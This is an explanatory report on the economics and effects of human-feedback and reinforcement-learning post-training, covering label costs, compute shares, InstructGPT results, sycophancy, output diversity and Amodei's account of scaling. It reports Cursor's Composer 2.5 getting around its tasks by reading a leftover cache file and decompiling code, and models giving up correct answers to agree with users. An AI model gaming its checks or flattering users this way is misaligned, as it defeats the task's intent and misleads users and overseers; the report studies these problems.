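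Lee and colleagues estimate the price of an AI label from what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in 2023. Each judgment used about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and each pair needed two judgments:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06.

They estimated that a human label costs $0.67, so a million labels would cost about $60,000 from an AI instead of $670,000 from people. The calculation leaves out the work of setting up the labeling model and the cost of training human labelers. In a blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) estimates about 2.6 cents per pair for a different system, including the compute to train on the data. That figure is less reliable because Sarr assumes that chips generate text as efficiently as they train on it.

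AI labels are also faster to get. A lab can change its instructions and relabel a whole dataset without briefing anyone or waiting for weekly batches. Lambert writes that many new teams now skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. For a small team, avoiding a six-week contract with a vendor may matter as much as the price.

### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, software can check the result, so no one has to judge its quality. It can run a program against tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. Training on these checks, called verifiable rewards, requires neither labelers nor a reward model. Verifiable rewards do not help with tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where quality is a matter of judgment.

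Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, has the policy attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The passing attempts are then 0.75 above average and become more likely, while the failing ones are 0.25 below and become less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

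Training therefore needs a constant supply of problems at the right difficulty. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, describes one way to get them. A model deletes a feature from a working program, and the policy has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests supply the reward. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version, and made them harder as the model improved.

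Checks can fail too. In one of these tasks, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a Java file to reconstruct the code it needed. Cursor found these cases by using AI agents to monitor the training. But an engineer can inspect and repair a faulty test, unlike an inaccurate reward model.

### Why reinforcement learning became a large compute expense

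Over-optimization limits how long a policy can train against a reward model. A good test stays reliable however much the policy changes, so developers can train against it for much longer. Using a test also removes the other limit on the length of a run, which is the need to collect new comparisons.

The outputs are also longer. OpenAI's summaries in 2020 had at most 48 tokens, whereas Cursor reports that one attempt at a coding task can run to hundreds of thousands. At the end of an attempt, the policy may receive only a pass or a fail, which conveys at most one bit of information. If it passes one time in a hundred, each result conveys 0.08 bits on average.

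Writing these attempts also uses the chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so counting operations understates reinforcement learning's share of the total cost.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) shows how long such training can continue. One run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. That is about 13 times as many GPU-hours as OpenAI's 2020 PPO run used on a slightly smaller model, and the newer run had faster chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost $200,000. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

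### How large is its share now?

Reinforcement learning for InstructGPT took 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that laboratories still generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the same firm, wrote that laboratories were intensely focused on increasing that spending.

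Few developers give post-training figures for a named model. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, put the post-training budget of its V3.2 model at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. A slide at xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 appeared to show as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's clearer statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* gives the highest confirmed share, reporting that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model.

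| Model | What the developer measured | Compared with pretraining | Share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | About 5% | About 5% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Reinforcement learning, unit unclear | Possibly about 100% | Possibly about 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | All post-training | More than 10% | More than 9% |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | All post-training | More than 100% | More than 50% |

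The R1 figure comes from the GPU-hours in the RLHF Book. The others are not directly comparable with it, because post-training includes supervised fine-tuning and other steps. xAI's slide probably refers to chip time. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, equal chip time would mean that reinforcement learning accounted for only about a third of the arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates the total cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, so half would be about $245 million.

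Composer 1.5 is also an unusual case, because a company that specializes in coding can get most of its rewards from tests. Digital Applied (2026), a business website, repeats another site's estimate that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into post-training, but Cursor's own announcement gives no figure. There is no figure for GPT-5 either, although Epoch AI believes OpenAI prioritized post-training because extra compute brought better returns there than in pretraining.

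Reinforcement learning may not keep taking a larger share of training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with total compute, though it extrapolates from experiments that include models with only 20 million parameters. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises at first and then falls. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord points out that the rapid growth so far was possible partly because reinforcement learning used so little compute at first.

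This compute should not count as a cost of human feedback. When a test supplies the reward, nobody judges the outputs, and the expense would be the same if nobody had trained a reward model on human comparisons. A developer may also use human preferences in the same run, and that part would count, but the table does not list it separately.

### What human preferences are still for

Human preferences matter most where no test exists, such as for tone, length, helpfulness and the handling of sensitive requests. Lambert thinks preference data is so rich that this kind of training is difficult to replace. He also notes that the preferred answer in a pair only has to be better than the other one, even if both are wrong. A model can therefore learn from comparisons on tasks where it never gives a fully satisfactory answer.

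Developers are now starting to use other methods for tasks that have relied on human preference training. For example, they can have a model grade answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and use the grade as the reward. Lambert describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

Cursor wanted Composer 2.5 to communicate better and to put the right amount of effort into each task, qualities it says existing benchmarks capture poorly. Cursor inserted a short hint at the point where the model had done something unwanted, recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities, and trained the model to match those probabilities without the hint. Cursor's announcement doesn't mention paying people to compare answers. People decided what good communication meant, but a few written hints replaced many judgments.

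Cursor also trains Composer on how real users interact with new versions of the model. This is human feedback in a broad sense, and it requires no labelers. But only companies that already have many users can collect it, and users' reactions are harder to interpret than a direct judgment of which output is better.

Developers also still check cheaper methods against human judgment. Lee and colleagues had to collect about 18,000 human ratings of the finished policies to show that AI labels worked. A laboratory that used the same AI system both to train a policy and to judge it could miss an error that the system made consistently.

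According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI now works mostly on reinforcement learning that teaches models to complete tasks. That suggests a change in what laboratories order from vendors, but it does not show that they now order fewer comparisons.

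Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, urges researchers to report separately the compute used to generate attempts, update the policy and score the results. Even these figures would not show whether cheaper methods have replaced human preference training, because a reward model needs the same compute to score an answer whether it learned from people or from another AI system.

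## How much improvement did the spending buy?

InstructGPT is the best-documented case for comparing the method's cost with its effect, because OpenAI published the compute, the amount of data and people's ratings of the results. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare models' answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

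Part of this gap arose because GPT-3 often continued the text of a request instead of carrying it out. One French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 added three more story assignments, as a page of school exercises might, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A well-chosen prompt could correct some of this behavior. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before every request, and the team used the version whose answers the reward model scored highest. With this text added, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%.

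The prompts may have favored InstructGPT, since they came from people using earlier versions of it. But the results changed little when labelers judged answers to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also invented fewer facts. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. The results on harmful text were weaker. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it had no advantage without that instruction. When told to be biased and offensive, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, one of which checks whether a model is more likely to use "he" or "she" for a mechanic.

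### What each stage contributed

These comparisons with GPT-3 combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To separate them, Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula can put this result on the same scale as the 85%. In that formula, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

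InstructGPT over GPT-3: log(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73
InstructGPT over the supervised model: log(0.734 / 0.266) ≈ 1.01

On this scale, almost 60% of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and the rest from supervised fine-tuning. The split is approximate, because the same conversion places GPT-3 with the special prompt slightly above the supervised model, while OpenAI's ranking places it below. The supervised model had also trained for longer on the written answers than the model that reinforcement learning started from.

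Automatic tests show that the two stages changed different things. The table gives scores for the models with 175 billion parameters.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning | InstructGPT (reinforcement learning plus pretraining text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| True and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
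| Toxicity when told to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity when told to be offensive (lower is better) | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| DROP reading test, no worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP reading test, with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

The first two rows come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. After supervised fine-tuning, about half of the model's answers were true, but nearly half of those were uninformative. Reinforcement learning made most answers both true and informative. The size of this gain depends heavily on the prompt. When OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers 32% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-3.

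Most of the reduction in toxicity when the model was told to be respectful had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning accounts for the sharp rise in toxicity when the model was told to be offensive.

OpenAI also tested whether free data could have replaced the labelers' work. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, and both models did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model fine-tuned on about 13,000 written answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that public datasets favor tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Paying for data that matched customers' requests was therefore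 worthwhile even without the later step of comparing outputs.

### Measuring the gain in compute

It is hard to weigh a preference rate of 85% against a cost in dollars or compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement a technique gives. The calculation has four steps:

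1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model that uses the same C together with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that ordinary training would need to reach this better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10 units of compute scores 60% on a test, and the technique raises its score to 70%. If ordinary training would need 50 units to reach 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

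Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for small models that used a technique and beat larger models that did not. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower limit on the gain. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The largest model took about 135 times as much compute as the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which Davidson and colleagues round to 130, and about 30 times as much as the 6-billion-parameter model.

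"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to get the same improvement without it. It estimates that InstructGPT's fine-tuning had a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on a few standard tests, and none on many others. The fine-tuning used about 0.31% as much compute as pretraining. Most of the other techniques reviewed in the paper had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20.

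The 3,900 is a product of two estimates. By their reading of OpenAI's chart of labelers' preferences, supervised fine-tuning improved on prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size did. Reinforcement learning then improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives 3,900. (A footnote multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520 instead, which does not match the rest of the paper.)

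Multiplying the two assumes that the gains are independent. Davidson and colleagues warn that combining techniques probably brings diminishing returns, so the combined gain could be much lower than the product. A gain of 3,900 would mean that the smallest InstructGPT model matched a GPT-3-style model trained with about 29 times the compute of the largest GPT-3. Such a model would cost about $160 million at the price that puts GPT-3's pretraining at $5.5 million. Nobody could check this match because nobody had trained such a model. Labelers did directly compare the smallest InstructGPT with the largest GPT-3, including the version with the special prompt, and that comparison supports a gain of more than 130.

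### When more compute does not help

Even a gain of 130 can be misleading because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, a high figure may mean only that extra training compute does little for the task. A larger GPT-3 predicts text better, but if the most likely text after a story assignment is another assignment, better prediction will not produce the story.

The three tests on which they report a gain of more than 130, TruthfulQA and two summarization tests, have this problem. On summaries, GPT-3 scored 0.197 with 6 billion parameters and 0.196 with 175 billion, so a slightly better score was enough to count as worth a huge increase in compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter model with only supervised fine-tuning also narrowly beat the largest GPT-3 on all three tests, so the gain is not evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. In OpenAI's results, each of the twelve models has the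 same score on both summarization tests, probably because of a copying error, which would leave results for only two tests.

The same arithmetic can also show an equally large loss. On DROP without worked examples, the largest InstructGPT scored 15.2, while the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 17.7. By this measure, the training hurt performance as much as making the model 130 times smaller. With worked examples in the prompt, however, InstructGPT scored 33.3 and the largest GPT-3 scored 35.3, so the model had kept most of its ability.

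The estimates also depend on which models researchers compare. Davidson and colleagues first estimated a gain of more than 9 on many tests from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. When they repeated the calculation with newer models, the estimate fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, and the eighth gave no meaningful result. They have little confidence in any single estimate, but think the estimates together give a fair idea of what such techniques typically achieve.

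### Why the compute shares differ

According to OpenAI's own figures, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, which is higher than the 0.31% figure.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute for each stage by counting tokens. For supervised fine-tuning, they multiplied 13,000 answers by 16 passes through the data and by 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 could read at once. This gave about 0.14% of the 300 billion tokens used in pretraining, which matches OpenAI's figure for that stage. For reinforcement learning, they multiplied 256,000 outputs by 2,048 tokens to get 0.17%, but this leaves out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in. Counted the same way, that text adds 1.4%, which brings the total for both stages to about 1.7%. The small remaining difference from OpenAI's figure could easily come from rounding and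 from the other networks used in reinforcement learning.

Neither share includes labor. If we add rough guesses for labelers' and researchers' pay, the project cost about 12% as much as GPT-3's pretraining. That would still be a very good price for a 130-fold gain, or even a 10-fold one, on the task customers were paying for.

The cheapest alternative was the special prompt, which took two people an hour each to find and closed about half of the gap on the Bradley–Terry scale. But the model has to process the prompt again with every request. In three cases Davidson and colleagues examined, adding worked examples to the prompt made each use 5 to 50 times as expensive. Training therefore makes more sense than prompting only if a model has many users.

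The comparisons may also overstate the improvement, because labelers who had produced the training data made most of them, and reinforcement learning had trained the model to produce what those labelers liked. Davidson and colleagues call this measure overly optimistic. A separate group of labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the preferences of the labelers who trained it. But OpenAI recruited both groups through the same vendors, and both had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted.

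### Did the training add abilities?

The results on DROP suggest that training can change how readily a model shows an ability without changing the ability much. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) included an influential early comparison of the model's scores before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams designed for people. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%.

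Laboratories now spend far more on post-training, but some recent open models show a similar pattern. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Post-training changed accuracy by only a few percentage points on three sets of multiple-choice questions, but by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA.

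The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that both sides have argued from vague definitions. Supporters point out that a little data is enough to adapt a model. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which should not happen if the model already has the ability. The paper instead measures the length of the program one must add to a model to reach a given performance. Post-trained models need much shorter programs than pretrained ones to reach the same strong performance. On this view, post-training mainly makes abilities easier to use.

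A rough calculation suggests the same for InstructGPT's human feedback. A ranking of nine outputs conveys at most 18.5 bits, so the 33,207 rankings in the training set contain at most about 614,000 bits, or 77 kilobytes, about the size of the text of a long magazine article. The model could have learned from the labelers' judgments which of its habits people liked, but not much about chemistry or French.

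This limit does not apply to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which can generate new feedback for as long as the developer pays for compute. Most of the recent experiments on eliciting and adding abilities use this kind of training for mathematics and programming. They show what the same algorithms can do, but they are only indirect evidence about human feedback.

Many of these experiments give a model several attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

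1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60%, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises only from 87% to nearly 100%. Researchers who see this pattern conclude that training has made existing solutions more frequent. If the trained model solves problems that the pretrained model never solves in the same number of attempts, they conclude that it has gained a new ability.

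*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies this test to a small mathematics model whose answers to 29 school-level problems had been corrected by reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were right. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a pretrained model's response brought its performance close to that of the version trained with reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives "Alright" as an example of such a cue for Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models. It also cites 2025 studies which found that pretrained models already go back over their steps and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so.

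*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a plausible reason why reinforcement learning would have this limit. The model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, and this happens on the problems that most require new methods. Training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve, because the model abandons rare approaches that occasionally worked. The paper argues that developers can get past the limit by giving the model outside help until it starts to succeed.

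*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by improving the simple steps from which a model builds a complex solution. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time. In practice, the model has gained the ability to solve the problem, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

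Longer training also helps. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that accuracy rose from 30% to 41% when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, and concludes that sustained training can add modest improvements in reasoning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes a 2025 experiment in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies that the original model lacked. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that training makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve and may teach it something new on problems just beyond its reach.

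The evidence for elicitation is therefore strongest for human preference training, which uses little information and has a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The evidence is weaker for long training on automatic checks, and results from small models trained briefly are weak evidence of what the largest laboratories can achieve. But bringing out an existing ability can be very useful, because a model that gives the right answer once in 64 attempts doesn't help much if the user cannot tell which attempt is right.

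### Flattery

Human preference training can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than the corrections.

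Training then amplifies this bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when optimization is weak, sycophancy rises if the reward model scores agreement above correction on average, and falls if it scores correction higher. To test this, they generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised version.

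Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as labelers did at Anthropic and Meta. Someone who believes the mistake in a prompt may well prefer an answer that repeats it. The researchers have not tested this, but if they are right, assigning the two tasks to different people would reduce the bias inexpensively.

Sycophancy has other sources besides preference training. Yao and colleagues waited until a model had answered a question correctly, then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often, and most released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. In the Tülu 3 models, the supervised version gave in most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo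 2, another model family, the problem grew at every training stage. Pretrained models were also already influenced by claims in the question itself, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. All the models in the main experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may behave differently.

### Reduced variety

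Preference training also makes a model's outputs more alike. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that this follows from the mathematics of the method. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives each half the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a difference in reward of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The best policy under a KL penalty then gives A with odds of

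exp(0.41 / β) to 1.

With β equal to 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the population. Developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to the paper. At 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. A slight majority preference, even for one synonym over another, becomes a nearly certain choice. Real training runs usually stop short of the best policy, so the effect is weaker in practice.

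*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) measured how much summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 varied in meaning. The model learned to summarize Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. It scored 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. But when the researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to adapt the models to news articles, every version scored 0.30 or 0.31.

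Supervised fine-tuning can cause much of the loss of variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that answers to open-ended questions are already strikingly similar after that stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that, across 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 38% of the pretrained model's variety in a line of ordinary assistants and 62% in a line of reasoning models. Which stage causes the larger loss also depends on the model's size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes story-writing tests of OLMo 2 in which supervised fine-tuning reduced the range of likely continuations by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

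Neither problem would show up in InstructGPT's 85% preference rate. If labelers like being agreed with, a more sycophantic model wins more comparisons, so its flattery counts as an improvement. A labeler who sees one answer from each model also can't tell that a model gives nearly the same answer to everyone who asks.

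## Was it a reason for building larger language models?

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and later led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, has said that OpenAI made its language models larger because the earlier ones were too weak to train on human feedback. If he is right, some of the compute used for pretraining should be counted toward RLHF. Pretraining GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with 60 for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. Counting even a tenth of GPT-3's pretraining toward RLHF would raise the total from 60 to 424 petaflop/s-days.

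### What Amodei said

Amodei made the remark in *Building Anthropic*, a video Anthropic released in late 2024 in which its co-founders talk about how they met and why they left OpenAI. One of them recalled that making models bigger had started to work at OpenAI and then "kept on eerily working" through GPT-2, the scaling laws research and GPT-3.

Jared Kaplan added that safety had also drawn them to language. People worried at the time that AI might become very powerful without understanding human values, and a language model would have to absorb some of that unstated knowledge. (Jan Leike has since argued similarly that systems trained only on games might have become clever without learning how people think about morality.) Amodei then brought up human feedback, which he called "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on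 top of".

A colleague, apparently the researcher Chris Olah, gave forecasting as another reason for building larger models. The scaling work belonged to the safety team Amodei had started, which thought predicting AI trends would persuade others to take both the team and safety seriously. Someone at the table agreed.

The exchange lasted about half a minute, and nobody objected. Taken literally, "the whole reason" excludes forecasting and Kaplan's point about human values, so Amodei was probably exaggerating in an informal conversation. He also didn't say which models he meant, or whether he was describing his own motive or OpenAI's. Before the video, an OpenAI employee had reportedly told an outsider that human feedback was part of the reason for scaling, but that report is anonymous and secondhand.

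### Documents from 2019 and 2020

The best evidence for the forecasting reason is *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), a set of slides from April 2019, when Geoffrey Irving was working on human feedback for language models at OpenAI. The slides list four groups within the safety team. The Foresight group studied how neural networks scale, to "help know if/when this AGI stuff might happen". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) A separate group, Reflection, worked on learning what people want by asking them questions. So the safety team was already studying scaling nine months before Kaplan and his colleagues published their scaling laws.

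In his chart, Irving put natural language under Capabilities, a different branch of OpenAI, and did not present larger models as a step toward human feedback. This is only weak evidence against Amodei's account, because the chart was a partial overview at the start of a talk about debate.

The talk also suggests that the safety team wanted capable models for more than basic human feedback. Irving warned that direct human feedback might fail once AI systems passed human level, and that AI systems would then have to help people supervise them, for instance by debating each other. In 2023 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that model quality had limited the attempts at debate, because two models have to argue coherently enough for a person to judge them. He may have meant this whole family of methods when he spoke of RLHF in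 the founders' conversation.

Forecasting explains the scaling research better than it explains GPT-3. Researchers can measure a trend with many models of different sizes, none of them record-breaking. Kaplan and his colleagues worked with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Training GPT-3 tested their forecast, but it also gave OpenAI a model to sell.

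OpenAI's papers gave mainly scientific reasons for building larger language models. The GPT-2 paper of 2019 aimed at general systems that could do many tasks without a labeled dataset for each one. The scaling laws paper of 2020 studied how prediction error falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. The GPT-3 paper, also from 2020, showed that a large model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

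The GPT-3 paper mentions human feedback in its discussion of limitations. The researchers expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually not be enough. They suggested learning the objective from people as one possible remedy, citing the 2019 preference paper. They proposed this as an addition to large models and did not give it as the purpose of building them. But research papers seldom record every motive behind the work, and the researchers had little reason to explain a safety team's long-term plans in this one.

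### People who worked on both

Amodei's account is plausible partly because many of the same people worked on both human feedback and larger models. The table shows who wrote each paper.

| Author | Preferences, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | Preferences, 2019 | Scaling laws, 2020 | GPT-3, 2020 | Summarization, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alec Radford | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
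| Jeffrey Wu | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Daniel Ziegler | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jared Kaplan | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Five of the eight people who wrote the 2019 preference paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors, and only Amodei co-wrote all six papers. Anyone planning to build a larger model and then train it on human feedback could have done both with largely the same colleagues. However, Christiano and Irving, who led the preference work, did not co-write the GPT-2, scaling laws or GPT-3 papers.

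The overlap in authors does not prove that the projects had the same purpose. Radford was already studying what language models learn from plain text when he helped Christiano with the 2017 prototype. Christiano has written that Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment, and that it was a natural thing to try once researchers at Google had invented the transformer. Christiano's remark is about how the GPT models began. Amodei could still have pushed for larger versions because he wanted to train them on human feedback, so the two accounts could both be right.

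### Were the earlier models too weak?

Amodei was right that the models of 2017 were too weak, since Christiano's prototype did not look good enough to scale up. It is less clear whether GPT-2 was too weak, because it picked up a new style easily but mostly copied when it had to summarize. Researchers who saw those summaries had good reason to want a stronger model.

The preference team did not use OpenAI's largest models as soon as they existed, as one would expect if human feedback had been the whole reason for scaling. In 2019 it used a version of GPT-2 about half the size of the largest one. Its 2020 paper on summaries came out about three months after the GPT-3 paper, but the largest model it used had 6.7 billion parameters, one twenty-sixth as many as GPT-3. The delay suggests that OpenAI had other uses for GPT-3 in the meantime, but it doesn't refute Amodei, because reinforcement learning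 on the largest models would have been expensive and the software was still new.

InstructGPT later showed that human feedback did not need a model as large as GPT-3. Labelers preferred its smallest version to GPT-3, even though that version was slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2. The small model had been trained on more text than GPT-2, so it was probably a better starting point. Nobody knew this result in 2019, so it isn't evidence of anyone's motives, but it weakens the case for treating GPT-3's full cost as a necessary expense of RLHF.

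### Amodei's other accounts

In other interviews, Amodei has traced his belief in scaling to experiments that had nothing to do with human feedback. He told Patel that he formed it gradually between 2014 and 2017. At the Chinese internet company Baidu, he found that speech recognition kept improving as he added layers, data and training time. He later saw the same pattern in robotics and in the video game Dota. GPT-1 convinced him to apply the idea to language, because a little extra training could adapt the model to many tasks.

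Amodei and Midha (2023), in *Improving AI*, discussed the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 before an audience of company founders. Amodei recalled that GPT-2 could translate English into French, very badly, after seeing five examples in its prompt. He took this as the start of something with no obvious limit. He mentioned human feedback only later, to explain how Anthropic's constitutional AI differed from it. But Midha, an investor, had asked why he was confident that scaling would keep working. Amodei may have had other reasons for wanting larger models, so leaving human feedback out of his answer proves little about whether it was one of them.

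Amodei's account of the period after GPT-3 fits his claim somewhat better. He told Patel that in 2020 he thought models had grasped much of "the essence of language", and wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than further scaling. He considered using as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. This resembles a plan to build a capable model first and then train it on other objectives, but he described the benefit as better performance, and human feedback was only one of the possible objectives.

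Amodei told Patel about his old memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* in early 2026. He recalled that it listed about seven things that matter in AI, including compute, data, training time and an objective that keeps working at any scale. He now describes human feedback as one kind of reward that can supply such an objective. He said the memo was not specifically about language models. He dated it to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018, so his memory of the order of events is not fully reliable.

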